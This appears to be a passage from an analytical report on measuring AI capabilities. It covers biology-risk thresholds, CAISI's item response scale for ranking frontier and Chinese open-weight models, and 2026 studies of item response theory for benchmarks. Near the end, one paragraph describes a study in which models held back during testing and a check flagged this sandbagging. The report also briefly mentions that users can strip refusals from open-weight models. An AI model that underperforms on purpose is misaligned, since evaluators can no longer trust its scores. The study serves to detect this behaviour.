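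VCT plays a limited part in the decision. Anthropic considers a score notable if it reaches the expert average of 22.1%, and all the models in the first table scored well above that. A score well below the average would have been some evidence that a model lacked relevant knowledge. Once a model has passed the average, a few more points don't change the decision.

This argument works when two models share a developer and a kind of access. It is weaker for models whose weights are public, such as Reflection AI's Beam. AISI points out that users can cheaply remove the refusals trained into such models, and that developers can't fix weaknesses after release. A government deciding which public models to worry about first would have good reason to want a ranking.

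Anthropic's own decisions also depend on more than the two thresholds. It restricts access to advanced biology capabilities more tightly for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 than for weaker models, including Opus 5, although it places none of them above CB-2. To do this, Anthropic has to judge which models are stronger. It couldn't have based that judgement on VCT scores, because Opus 5 outscored Mythos 5 on the earlier version of the test.

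A more serious objection to ignoring ties is that a developer also needs to know how close a model is to the next threshold. A test on which scores have stopped rising can't provide a warning, because a model just above CB-1 and one just below CB-2 might get the same result. A harder version of VCT would only partly help, because CB-2 concerns new research, and a model could know all the published virology without being able to replace a leading researcher. Anthropic regards its automated tests as necessary but insufficient for this judgement. It classed Mythos 5.1 as below CB-2 largely because of weaknesses that experts saw when working with the model, including a lack of original ideas and poor strategic judgement.

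Models score further below the maximum in expert exercises, but the results are noisy. In one exercise, reviewers rated Mythos 5.1's usefulness from 0 to 4. The biology experts gave it a median of 2. Two of the chemistry experts considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Disagreement this large could easily hide a modest difference between two models.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and judged that it was also below CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees. He quotes results from an exercise in which teams of experts worked with the model for 16 hours. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without the model, compared with 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. No team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Neither measure is near a ceiling, and the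 estimate in days has no maximum, although it depends on the graders' judgement.

Mowshowitz still doubts that the expert exercises would catch a sudden jump in capability before it happened. Gradual improvement in the scores would give little warning if someone found a way around the weaknesses that currently hold the models back. This doubt applies at least as strongly to VCT, where the newest models' scores have barely moved. He also asks what result would have led Anthropic to decide that the model had crossed the CB-2 threshold. Outsiders can see that a feasibility score of 3 is seven points below the maximum, but without an answer they can't tell how far it is from the threshold.

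## CAISI's item response model, which puts models on one scale

A virology score and a hacking score have no common unit, so comparing them can't show which of two models is more capable overall. CAISI puts models on one scale by fitting an item response model, called 1PL, to the results of many tests at once. In 1PL, success depends only on the gap between a model's ability and a task's difficulty. CAISI used this method in 2026 reports on three Chinese models: DeepSeek V4 Pro in May, and GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July. All three are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them.

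CAISI's (2026) report on DeepSeek V4 Pro used the results of 35 AI models on 16 benchmarks. Not every model has to take every test, because each ability estimate uses only the tasks that the model attempted, and models that took several tests link the difficulties of those tests. CAISI says it chose the 1PL model because it is simple and predicts results well.

In May, CAISI gave equal weight to each of five domains (hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics), and equal weight to each benchmark within a domain, so that the largest tests would not dominate. SWE-Bench Verified has 489 software problems, while the mathematics test OTIS-AIME-2025 has 30. If we apply those weights to the nine tests in CAISI's table of results, one OTIS problem counts about 11 times as much as one SWE-Bench problem.

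These weights largely determine the ranking. In an ordinary 1PL fit, two AI models that took the same tasks rank by their total scores. With CAISI's weights, they rank by the average of their domain averages, which anyone could calculate without a statistical model. The 1PL model is still useful because it can put AI models that took different tests on one scale and express the gaps between them as odds of success.

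### Converting points into odds

CAISI calls its scores "IRT-estimated Elo", after the rating system used in chess. A lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving any given task by ten, so one unit of ability in the 1PL formula is about 174 points. Only differences between scores are meaningful, because adding 100 points to every model's score and every task's difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. Scores from separate fits are also not directly comparable. CAISI used a somewhat different set of tests in July than in May, so a score of 800 may not represent the same ability in both months.

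In May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999. The gap of 261 points converts to a ratio of odds as follows:

10^(261/400) ≈ 4.5

On a task that Opus 4.6 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 82% of the time. If Opus 4.6 has a 10% chance, GPT-5.5 should have about 33%, and if Opus 4.6 has a 90% chance, GPT-5.5 should have about 98%.

The factor of 4.5 applies to the odds of solving a single task. The ratio of odds calculated from total scores is usually smaller. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, a hacking test, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and Opus 4.6 scored 46%, which gives a ratio of 2.9. The 1PL model predicts a smaller ratio when a test mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose Opus 4.6 has a 90% chance on half of the tasks and a 10% chance on the other half, for 50% overall. GPT-5.5 would score about 65%, and the ratio would be 1.9, even though it is 4.5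 on every task.

### The tests that separated the models

The table shows CAISI's May results. PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, asks a model to rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language. CTF-Archive-Diamond contains 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges, hacking puzzles in which the solver must recover a hidden piece of text. CAISI drew them from a training platform at Arizona State University.

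| Domain | Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% (imputed) | 32% |
| Software | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% | 73% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | 46% | missing |
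| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% | 90% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% | 93% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% | 92% |
| All | Score in points | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 |

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), completed on 8 July, dropped ARC-AGI-2 and added ExploitBench, the test of attacks on Chrome's browser engine described earlier. The next table shows the range of scores for the report's five models: GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.5, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8.

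| Test | Lowest score | Highest score | Spread in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 70.5% | 38.5 |
| PortBench | 41.7% | 80.1% | 38.4 |
| ExploitBench (four models) | 21.4% | 57.2% | 35.8 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 73.6% | 89.6% | 16.0 |
| FrontierScience | 73.5% | 83.0% | 9.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 90.4% | 95.5% | 5.1 |
| SMT 2025 | 95.0% | 98.7% | 3.7 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97.1% | 100% | 2.9 |
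| PUMaC 2024 | 95.5% | 97.7% | 2.2 |

All five models scored between 95% and 100% on all three mathematics tests. The order within that range means little, since Mythos Preview came first on PUMaC and last on SMT. Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, supplied a prompt with instructions for how the model should lay out its answer. CAISI found that mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without this prompt, a larger difference than the spread between the five models on any of the three tests.

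CAISI lists GPT-5.5's perfect OTIS score as 100.0 ± 0.0. The ± 0.0 is a mistake that comes from the usual standard-error formula, which gives zero for any perfect score. The error margins on the other models' scores suggest about 210 attempts in total at the 30 problems. Even 210 successes in 210 independent attempts would be compatible with a true solve rate as low as 98%.

A saturated domain can have little effect on the ranking even if it has the same weight as the others. Averaged across the tests in each domain, the July models' scores differ by at most 2 points in mathematics, compared with about 26 in software and 31 in hacking (among the four models that took both hacking tests). If CAISI kept its equal weights, a model's position on the "overall" scale depended mostly on its software and hacking results.

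The saturated tests matter more when two models are close. A 1PL fit gives a three-point lead at 95% the same influence on the ranking as a three-point lead at 45% on an equally weighted test, even though the lead at 95% is more likely to come from a faulty question or an awkward prompt.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 ± 28 in May, and GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller and cheaper OpenAI model, scored 749 ± 46. The 51-point lead means that DeepSeek's odds of solving a task are about 1.3 times GPT-5.4 mini's. On a task that GPT-5.4 mini solves half the time, DeepSeek should succeed about 57% of the time.

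If the errors in the two scores are independent, the 95% interval for the difference is 51 ± 54 points, which ranges from DeepSeek being 3 points behind to 105 ahead. DeepSeek is probably ahead on this suite, but the difference is just short of statistically significant at the usual 95% level. Both models attempted many of the same tasks, so, as with METR's time horizons, the difference may be more certain than this calculation suggests.

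Gaps in the data are a bigger problem. GPT-5.4 mini has no score on ARC-AGI-2, the only abstract reasoning test in the table, because of technical problems with the run. This may be one reason its interval is wider. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, DeepSeek attempted only some of the tasks, and CAISI used its item response model to estimate the score on the full test. The two models' equal scores of 32% are weak evidence that they are equally good at hacking, because DeepSeek's score is partly a prediction.

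More than half of DeepSeek's lead comes from three mathematics tests on which both models scored at least 90%. On the tests with scores for both models, DeepSeek is almost 5 points ahead in mathematics, 2 points ahead in software, 1.5 points ahead in science and level in hacking. A gap the size of the one in mathematics could easily come from how the models formatted their answers.

CAISI treated the two models as similar in capability and compared their costs, with GPT-5.4 mini as the American reference. On tasks that both models solved, DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven tests, and its costs ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher across the seven. Cost separated the models more clearly than their scores did, as it did for the two Astra models on Zero Energy.

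### Different hacking skills in one score

In July, CAISI fitted one 1PL model to all the domains and another to the hacking tests alone. Overall, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, was similar in capability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier, in December 2025. In hacking, it was similar to Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February 2026, about four months before GLM-5.2. The overall score alone would therefore have made GLM-5.2 seem further behind than it was in hacking, the domain most relevant to misuse.

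A separate hacking score can still hide differences between hacking skills. Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench (57.2% to 40.7%) but trailed it on CTF-Archive-Diamond (65.6% to 70.5%). Under the 1PL model, the more capable AI should do better on both tests, apart from chance. So either one result is due to chance or the tests partly measure different skills.

GPT-5.5's 4.9-point lead on CTF-Archive-Diamond could well be chance, since it is only about 1.3 standard errors. Mythos Preview's 16.5-point lead on ExploitBench is more than ten standard errors by CAISI's figures, but those standard errors are probably too small. CAISI gives each ExploitBench score a standard error of 1.1 points, which is what the usual formula produces for about 2,000 independent observations (16 flags on each of 41 vulnerabilities, in three attempts). The flags aren't independent, as explained earlier, and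 neither are repeated attempts at the same vulnerability.

Even so, the ExploitBench lead is probably real, because Lee and Brumley's own runs, described earlier, also put Mythos Preview well ahead. Both sets of results suggest that Mythos Preview was better at turning a known vulnerability into a working attack, but they don't settle which model was better at capture-the-flag puzzles. A single hacking score would put Mythos Preview ahead without showing that its advantage came entirely from one of the two tests.

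### Kimi K3's score from a single test

AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3's hacking ability and published the results on 23 July, a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model. The institutes could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. CAISI placed Kimi K3 on the hacking scale using ExploitBench alone and gave it a wider interval than the other models, whose scores came from more tasks and more kinds of hacking.

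A wider interval accounts for the small number of tasks, but it may not account for the chance that Kimi K3 is unusually good or bad at exploit development compared with other kinds of hacking. If we convert total scores directly into odds, Mythos Preview is about 115 points ahead of GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench and about 40 points behind it on CTF-Archive-Diamond. This conversion is rough because the odds for a total score understate the gap on single tasks, but it suggests that the choice of test can easily move a model by 100 points or more.

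The main conclusion about Kimi K3 doesn't depend on such adjustments. It scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, against an average of 76.2% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder. The leading models achieved full code execution on an average of 20 vulnerabilities, and Kimi K3 on none. On The Last Ones, the leading models reached step 28.5 on average, 11.5 steps further than Kimi K3. Kimi K3 was therefore well behind them on two quite different tests, but ahead of GLM-5.2 on both.

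The size of Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2 is less certain. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in the report of 8 July, but 24.4% in the Kimi K3 assessment two weeks later. CAISI doesn't explain the change in either report. The three-point difference is more than twice the standard error that CAISI's figures imply for a difference between two separate sets of runs. Either the institutes changed something in the test or its scoring, or the published error estimates are too small. Kimi K3's lead of about eight points is larger than this discrepancy, but not by enough to make the exact figure reliable.

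ExploitBench was one of the best tests for separating models in July 2026, but GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on it in September. The scoring was more generous, but the result still suggests that ExploitBench may not separate the newest models. GPT-5.5 scored 70.5% on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which left room for higher scores, but a model two generations newer may score much closer to 100%.

### How far behind DeepSeek was

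CAISI also uses the scale to estimate how many months Chinese models lag behind American ones. In the July report, it plots each model's score against its release date and fits a straight line through each country's frontier models, meaning those that outscored every earlier model from the same country. The lag is the time between American models reaching a given score and Chinese models reaching it.

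In May, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, because it performed similarly to GPT-5, which was released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek estimated three to six months. CAISI noted that on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

Sampling error is too small to explain this disagreement. If GPT-5 also scored around 800, the best American score rose by about 460 points in roughly eight months, or a little under 60 points a month. At that rate, the 28-point margin of error on DeepSeek's score equals about half a month of progress. CAISI's estimate and the top of DeepSeek's range differ by two months, or more than 100 points.

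The choice of tests explains much more. Opus 4.6 led DeepSeek by 199 points in CAISI's May results, although DeepSeek did better on four of the nine tests (FrontierScience and the three mathematics tests). Opus 4.6 led by one point on GPQA-Diamond and five on SWE-Bench Verified, but by 14 to 17 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. Those last three tests make up half of the suite in the table under CAISI's weights, and without them the two models would have been almost level.

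Outsiders can only partly check those three results. CAISI keeps PortBench private, and it used a version of ARC-AGI-2 whose tasks are not public. CTF-Archive-Diamond is public, but DeepSeek's score on it is the imputed one. If DeepSeek thought PortBench was unfair to its model, for instance because the tasks favored a programming style common in American models, it couldn't examine them for evidence.

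There are still good reasons to rely on these tests. Developers can't train a model, deliberately or by accident, on tasks they have never seen, so a private test is better protected against inflated scores. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA-Diamond to show that it had run the model properly. And on three of the tests where DeepSeek's model matched Opus 4.6, all in mathematics, both scored above 90%, so even a substantial difference in ability might not show.

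DeepSeek's pattern of results has at least two plausible explanations. Its developers may have trained it more heavily on material resembling the public tests, which would inflate its scores there. Or it may really be as good as Opus 4.6 at science and mathematics but worse at long programming and hacking tasks, in which case no single lag describes it well. Total scores can't distinguish between these explanations, but testing both models on new, unpublished mathematics problems would help if the problems were hard enough that neither model came close to the maximum score.

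CAISI answers the charge that it chose convenient tests by saying it committed to its overall suite before it saw the results. This is a good answer to one form of the objection, because the eight-month figure would be worthless if CAISI had run 20 tests and kept the nine that made DeepSeek look worst. But a suite fixed in advance can still favour certain skills. CAISI gave abstract reasoning as much weight as all of mathematics, and others could reasonably choose different weights. The report also doesn't point to a public record of the commitment, so readers have to trust that CAISI made it.

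The commitment covers the overall score but not every chart. One panel in the May report shows only tests on which DeepSeek lagged behind the American models, and the panel next to it shows the tests that DeepSeek had reported. Comparing the two shows how much the choice of tests matters, but a reader who saw only the first panel would overestimate the gap.

A later estimate of the lag, from outside government, is similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index from the research group Epoch AI to compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the model files private. The best open-weight model on the index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored about the same as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. This estimate concerns a newer model and only hacking, so it doesn't directly confirm CAISI's figure, but it makes it less likely that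 a lag of more than half a year is just a product of CAISI's private tests.

### After the Kimi K3 assessment

CAISI has not published an evaluation of another model since July, going by the list of AI news on NIST's website in early December 2026. It has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using the Trump administration's term for AI, "super intelligence". ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported in November that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Congress began asking in August why the reports on AI systems had stopped. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally, and critics worry that this could lead to altered or muted findings.

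The centre has continued to work on testing methods. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test the company Scale made to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. On 24 November, the centre published draft guidance on measuring how much AI improves people's performance, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments until February 2027. Neither publication places new models on the 1PL scale.

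In May, CAISI promised a fuller account of that scale "in the near future", but NIST's list of AI news did not include one as of early December. A one-page appendix to the July report on GLM-5.2 is the closest substitute. It explains the trend lines and the separate fit for hacking but doesn't mention the weights.

Several details that affect close comparisons are still unknown. CAISI describes its 1PL model as a model of correct and incorrect answers, but doesn't explain how the fit uses the partial-credit scores from ExploitBench and PortBench. It doesn't say how it calculates the intervals, or whether they allow for tasks that are related to one another. It also hasn't published the estimated difficulty of each task. With those estimates and each model's results on each task, outsiders could check whether the three mathematics tests contain any problems still hard enough to separate the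 leading models. They could also rerun the fit without PortBench, or with different weights, to see whether DeepSeek V4 Pro stays ahead of GPT-5.4 mini.

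## Whether item response theory works for AI models

Psychologists developed item response theory for exams that thousands of people take. CAISI applied it to 35 AI models, using the 1PL version, which assumes that every item separates strong test-takers from weak ones equally well. How much we can trust the scores depends on whether that assumption holds, how many models took the tests, whether one number can describe a model's ability, and whether the items are sound. Researchers tested these four factors on AI data in 2026, mostly with question sets rather than hacking tasks.

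### Equal discrimination

For *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected the responses of 192 AI models to 5,255 items from eight safety benchmarks. Two of the four authors work at AISI. In the 2PL fits, discrimination varied about tenfold within every benchmark. A likelihood-ratio test, which checks whether extra parameters improve the fit by more than chance would, rejected equal discrimination on all eight. The benchmarks measure how a model behaves, such as whether it refuses harmful requests, rather than what it can do, so the results may not fully apply to hacking or biology tests.

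Two other standard criteria, the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC), favoured different models. Both reward a good fit and penalise extra parameters, but BIC's penalty is heavier. The 2PL model had the better AIC on all eight benchmarks, while the 1PL model had the better BIC on seven. In the published figures, giving each item its own discrimination improved the fit (measured as twice the gain in log-likelihood) by an average of 2.6 to 5.7 per item, depending on the benchmark, compared with about 1 expected by chance. AIC's penalty is 2 per parameter, and BIC's is about 5 when some 170 models have taken the test, so on most benchmarks the average improvement exceeded AIC's penalty but not BIC's.

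Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute BIC's preference to its heavy penalty. They are probably right that the items differ in discrimination, but some of the tenfold spread in the estimates is noise, so the estimate for any single item may be unreliable. They split the models into two random halves and fitted the 2PL model to each. The 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half kept only 28% of it in the second half on one benchmark of harmful requests, and 38% on another. With priors, which pull extreme estimates towards typical values, they kept 68% and 76%.

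If discrimination varies roughly this much across CAISI's tasks, its conversion of points into odds is only a rough guide to single tasks. GPT-5.5 leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 261 points, or about 1.5 units of ability. In the 1PL model, that lead multiplies the odds of success by 4.5 on every task. If discrimination ranged from 0.3 to 3, the same lead would multiply the odds by about 1.6 on the least discriminating tasks and about 90 on the most discriminating ones.

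The choice between the 1PL and 2PL models can also change rankings. Suppose a test has 20 items of difficulty 0, ten with a discrimination of 2 and ten with a discrimination of 0.5. One AI model solves eight of the high-discrimination items and five of the others, and a second solves five of the high-discrimination items and eight of the others. The 1PL model gives them the same ability because each solved 13 items, while the 2PL model puts the first about half a unit ahead. *Position* (2025), a paper on what evaluators mean by capability, warns that readers can easily misinterpret such differences if evaluators don't state which theory of capability they are using.

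There are still good reasons to choose the 1PL model, especially when few AI models have taken the test. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) reports trying to fit both versions to the results of 15 AI models. The 1PL fit worked, but the 2PL fit did not converge, even with a penalty on extreme discriminations. Its ability estimates ranged from −15.9 to 11.1, when most abilities on such scales lie between about −3 and 3. The paper also favours the 1PL model because its fit preserved the AI models' ranking perfectly. That is weak evidence if the original ranking was by total score, because a 1PL fit reproduces that ranking however badly it describes the data.

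Another argument for the 1PL model is particularly relevant to dangerous capabilities. The 2PL model gives the most weight to items on which success correlates strongly with success on the rest of the test. It therefore gives little weight to an item that tests a rare but dangerous skill if that skill has little to do with the other items, while the 1PL model weights all items equally.

### Too few models

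A shortage of test-takers affects every version of item response theory. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) studied the problem by simulation in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, so they could compare estimates with known true values. They took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, generated artificial results under three item response models, and compared four estimation tools across 18,000 conditions. Classical tools could become unworkable on large benchmarks. Tools designed for large data sets could handle these benchmarks, but they gave unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few AI models or when the models' abilities didn't follow a bell curve.

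Jiang and colleagues recommend checking the sample size and running diagnostics before relying on the estimates. The paper on following instructions cites a traditional minimum of 200 test-takers for a stable 2PL fit. CAISI had 35 and Nguyen and Fithian had 26, so both had good reason to prefer the simpler statistical models they chose.

Adding items doesn't make up for a shortage of models, because the estimate for each item depends mainly on how many models attempted it. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a neural network to estimate the properties of 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks, and found that the benchmarks had significant shortcomings as measuring instruments. One of the tools in the simulation study also used a neural network.

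Even fewer models help estimate a hard item's difficulty, because only models with abilities near that difficulty provide much information about it. If five models each have even odds of solving an item and attempt it once, the standard error of its difficulty is about 0.9 units, or roughly 155 of CAISI's points, even if the evaluator knows the models' abilities exactly. Frontier evaluators rarely have many more than five models at that level.

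Running the same models again helps only a little. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) point out in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that repeated attempts can reduce noise but don't add independent test-takers. They suggest recording the probability a model assigns to the correct answer, where available, instead of only whether its answer was right. In their simulations, adding models with these probabilities improved the item estimates more efficiently than adding models with right-or-wrong results. But some developers don't release these probabilities, and there is no simple probability to use for a model that reasons before answering. A hacking task with hundreds of actions also has no single correct answer to assign a probability to.

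Even a large set of models may contain few independent ones. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) analyses 1,000 open-weight models on all 14,042 questions of MMLU, a test of general and academic knowledge. When the researchers estimated the questions' difficulty separately from two random halves of the models, the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.992. The 1,000 models included only 869 distinct ones, which came from 50 combinations of base family and size. The researchers consider this harmless for the item estimates. But each half contains close relatives of models in the other, so the agreement is weak evidence that the difficulties would hold for a new kind of model.

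Leaving out one developer's models at a time is a stricter check. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* reports this check for 122 models on 1,000 items from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and finds that the estimates of difficulty and discrimination stayed relatively stable. This is encouraging for question sets with results from many developers' models, but few dangerous capability tests have results from anywhere near that many models.

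Assumptions about the distribution of ability affect estimates most when a model has a perfect score. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues assume that abilities follow a standard bell curve, which gives even a perfect scorer a finite ability. Under that assumption, 30 successes on 30 items of difficulty 0 and discrimination 1 give an ability of about 2.4, compared with 4.6 under the Winsteps convention described earlier. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) also uses bell-curve assumptions, in a 1PL fit, and reports highly consistent estimates across several versions of them. That consistency is reassuring for models that fail a fair number of items, but the assumption still largely determines the estimate for a model that fails none.

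### More than one ability

Two models with equal ability scores can be good at different things. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,348 models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. A version of Microsoft's small Phi-3 model solved 3,253 items, and a larger model derived from DeepSeek-R1 solved 3,239. Exactly one of the two was right on 2,158 items.

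That count alone doesn't refute the 1PL model. Two equally capable models whose successes are partly luck will often succeed on different items. If each had a 56% chance of success on any given item, they would differ on about 49% of the items, more than the 37% that Luo and colleagues observed.

The pattern of successes is much stronger evidence. On 250 questions about the order of adjectives, the Phi model scored 92% and the DeepSeek model 56%. On 250 questions about geometric shapes, they scored 22% and 56%. Under the 1PL model, equally capable AIs have the same chance on each item, so both gaps should be close to zero, but they are about ten and eight standard errors wide. The 2PL model can't explain them either, because it also predicts that the more capable AI will do better on every item.

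Luo and colleagues used a latent space item response model, or LSIRM, which adds a term to the 1PL formula:

log(p/(1 − p)) = θ − δ − d

As before, θ is the AI model's ability and δ is the item's difficulty. The new term d is the distance between the AI model and the item on a two-dimensional map, which the method estimates from the results. Compared with what its overall ability would suggest, a model does better on items close to it and worse on items far away. Items that the same models tend to solve end up near each other, so researchers can look for what the items in a cluster have in common.

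One logic task has 250 yes-or-no questions. The correct answer is "Yes" for 122 of them and "No" for 128. A model called BgGPT got all the "Yes" questions right and all the "No" questions wrong, and another, Hebrew-Gemma, did the opposite. Their scores of 49% and 51% are what two models would get if one always answered "Yes" and the other always answered "No". A 1PL analysis of this task would place them almost level, without showing that neither had demonstrated any skill at logic.

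The position paper on item-level data reports a similar result for an older test of simple deduction about animals. The test's 1,000 items fell into three clusters that closely matched their correct answers. One cluster contained all 240 items with the answer "sheep", and another contained 326 of the 332 items with the answer "wolf". An apparent second ability can therefore be a tendency to answer in a particular way.

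Luo and colleagues estimated how much such tendencies raised or lowered each model's score, then removed that effect. The DeepSeek model rose from 344th to 97th of the 1,348 models, and the Phi model fell from 396th to 814th. But the adjusted ranking isn't necessarily more accurate. In a separate experiment with 2,399 items from four benchmarks, they scored 17 models once by the letter of the chosen option and once by its full text. Adjusting the letter-based ranking for answer tendencies lowered its correlation with the text-based ranking from 0.98 to 0.88.

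A model's tendency to favor yes or no answers could affect its scores on multiple-choice biology tests, but it can't affect a hacking challenge in which the model must retrieve a hidden value. Real differences in skill can affect scores on both. For example, CAISI's two hacking tests ranked Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in opposite orders.

A single score loses more information on some tests than on others. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that on the eight safety benchmarks, one factor explained 47% of the variation in models' abilities and three factors explained 77%. One factor leaves out so much partly because the benchmarks reward opposing behaviour. A model that refuses almost everything does well on tests of harmful requests and badly on a test of harmless requests that look harmful. Hacking tests don't conflict in this way, so a single score is probably less misleading for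 them.

Item-by-item results can also distinguish models whose ability scores are too close to separate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared 8,911 pairs of models using 40-item tests. Only 41 pairs had abilities too close to separate on every benchmark, and even those pairs got different results on a median of 1,052 items. Some of these differences are noise, since the same model, tested twice, gave different results on about 3% of the items in one benchmark and 25% in another. Still, when the researchers retested 16 model endpoints on 500 items each, they could identify 13 of the 14 distinct models by comparing the new results with the earlier ones.

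Such a fingerprint shows that two models are different, but not which is more capable, and it can't separate two perfect records.

The pattern of results can sometimes reveal that a model is holding back. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told some models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, either throughout the test or only on certain items. A check for improbable patterns, set to flag 10% of normal models by mistake, caught at least 90% of the runs in which models changed their behaviour on only some items. It caught only 35% of the runs in which they changed it throughout the test, because such a model looks like one with a different ability. To detect that kind of change, an evaluator would need an earlier estimate of the model's ability for comparison.

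### Faulty items

Stronger models should do better on a sound item than weaker ones. If they do worse, the item has negative discrimination, and it may have a wrong answer key, ambiguous wording or a broken grader. The position paper checked for this by correlating success on each item with the score on all the other items. Its data covered 66 models on 567 MMLU items and 72 newer models on 1,000 MMLU-Pro items. One MMLU item had a correlation of 0.84, while two others had correlations near zero or below. A smaller share of MMLU-Pro items discriminated poorly, but some still did even though experts had reviewed the questions.

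A low correlation is a reason to inspect an item, but it doesn't prove the item is faulty. With 66 models, the correlation for an item unrelated to ability has a standard error of about 0.12, so chance will make some items look better or worse than they are. If all but one or two models solve an item, its correlation depends entirely on which ones failed, so near the ceiling a faulty item can be hard to distinguish from one that is just too easy. Many MMLU-Pro items had already become very easy for the newer models.

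Land and Bikel (2026) searched for wrong answer keys among 20,986 items using the results of 114 models in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*. When they ranked the items from lowest to highest discrimination in an ordinary 2PL fit, 95% of the first 100 had wrong keys, but only 72.5% of the first 200 did. A 2PL curve can be flat but can't slope downwards, so it fits poorly when stronger models do worse on an item.

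Their own method uses a four-parameter model, which adds a lower and an upper limit to the probability of success:

p = c + (d − c)σ(a(θ − δ))

Here c is the success rate of a very weak model and d is that of an arbitrarily strong one (not the distance in LSIRM). Land and Bikel fit the curve to each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0. If the second curve fits better, models are more likely to reject the official answer the stronger they are, and the method flags the item. This raised precision to 98% for the first 100 items and 95% for the first 200.

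Precision depends on the number of models. The table shows what share of the first 100 flagged items had wrong answer keys, for this method and for a simpler one that counts how many of the ten strongest models disagree with the key.

| Models | Four-parameter method | Disagreement among the ten strongest |
|---|---|---|
| 114 | 98% | 89% |
| 57 | 97% | 88% |
| 29 | 90% | 86% |
| 15 | 85% | 85% |
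| 7 | 71% | 75% |

With 15 models, item response theory and the simple count are about equally good, and with seven the simple count is slightly better. An evaluator with results from only a few frontier models would therefore gain little from using item response theory.

The percentages may be too high, because GPT-5.4 decided which answer keys were wrong by weighing the judgements of several strong models. If strong models share a misconception, they will reject a correct key and GPT-5.4 may agree with them. Land and Bikel removed GPT-5.4 from the 114 models and got almost the same list, but they acknowledge that this doesn't rule out errors the other models share. They treat flagged items as candidates for human review. SecureBio could use such a list to check its virology test, where mistakes in the key are hard to notice.

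The flagged items can also help detect inflated scores. Land and Bikel found that most reward models, which developers use to grade other models' answers, agreed with the apparently wrong answer keys about 38% of the time. One agreed 78% of the time. It may have seen the answers in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

None of this helps with items on which every model gets the same result. Land and Bikel removed 1,685 such items, about 8% of the total, before fitting the curves. Most of these were items that every model had solved.

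### Choosing items to match the model

Adaptive testing makes better use of the sound items. Hofmann and colleagues applied it to language models under the name Fluid Benchmarking. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested it on their safety benchmarks, estimating item parameters from a random 75% of the models and using the rest to check how well a short test could predict the full score.

With ten items, the adaptive test had 18% to 34% less error than ten random items on three of the eight benchmarks. With 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five. This is probably because the adaptive test uses its best items first, while a larger random sample comes to resemble the full benchmark whose score it is used to predict.

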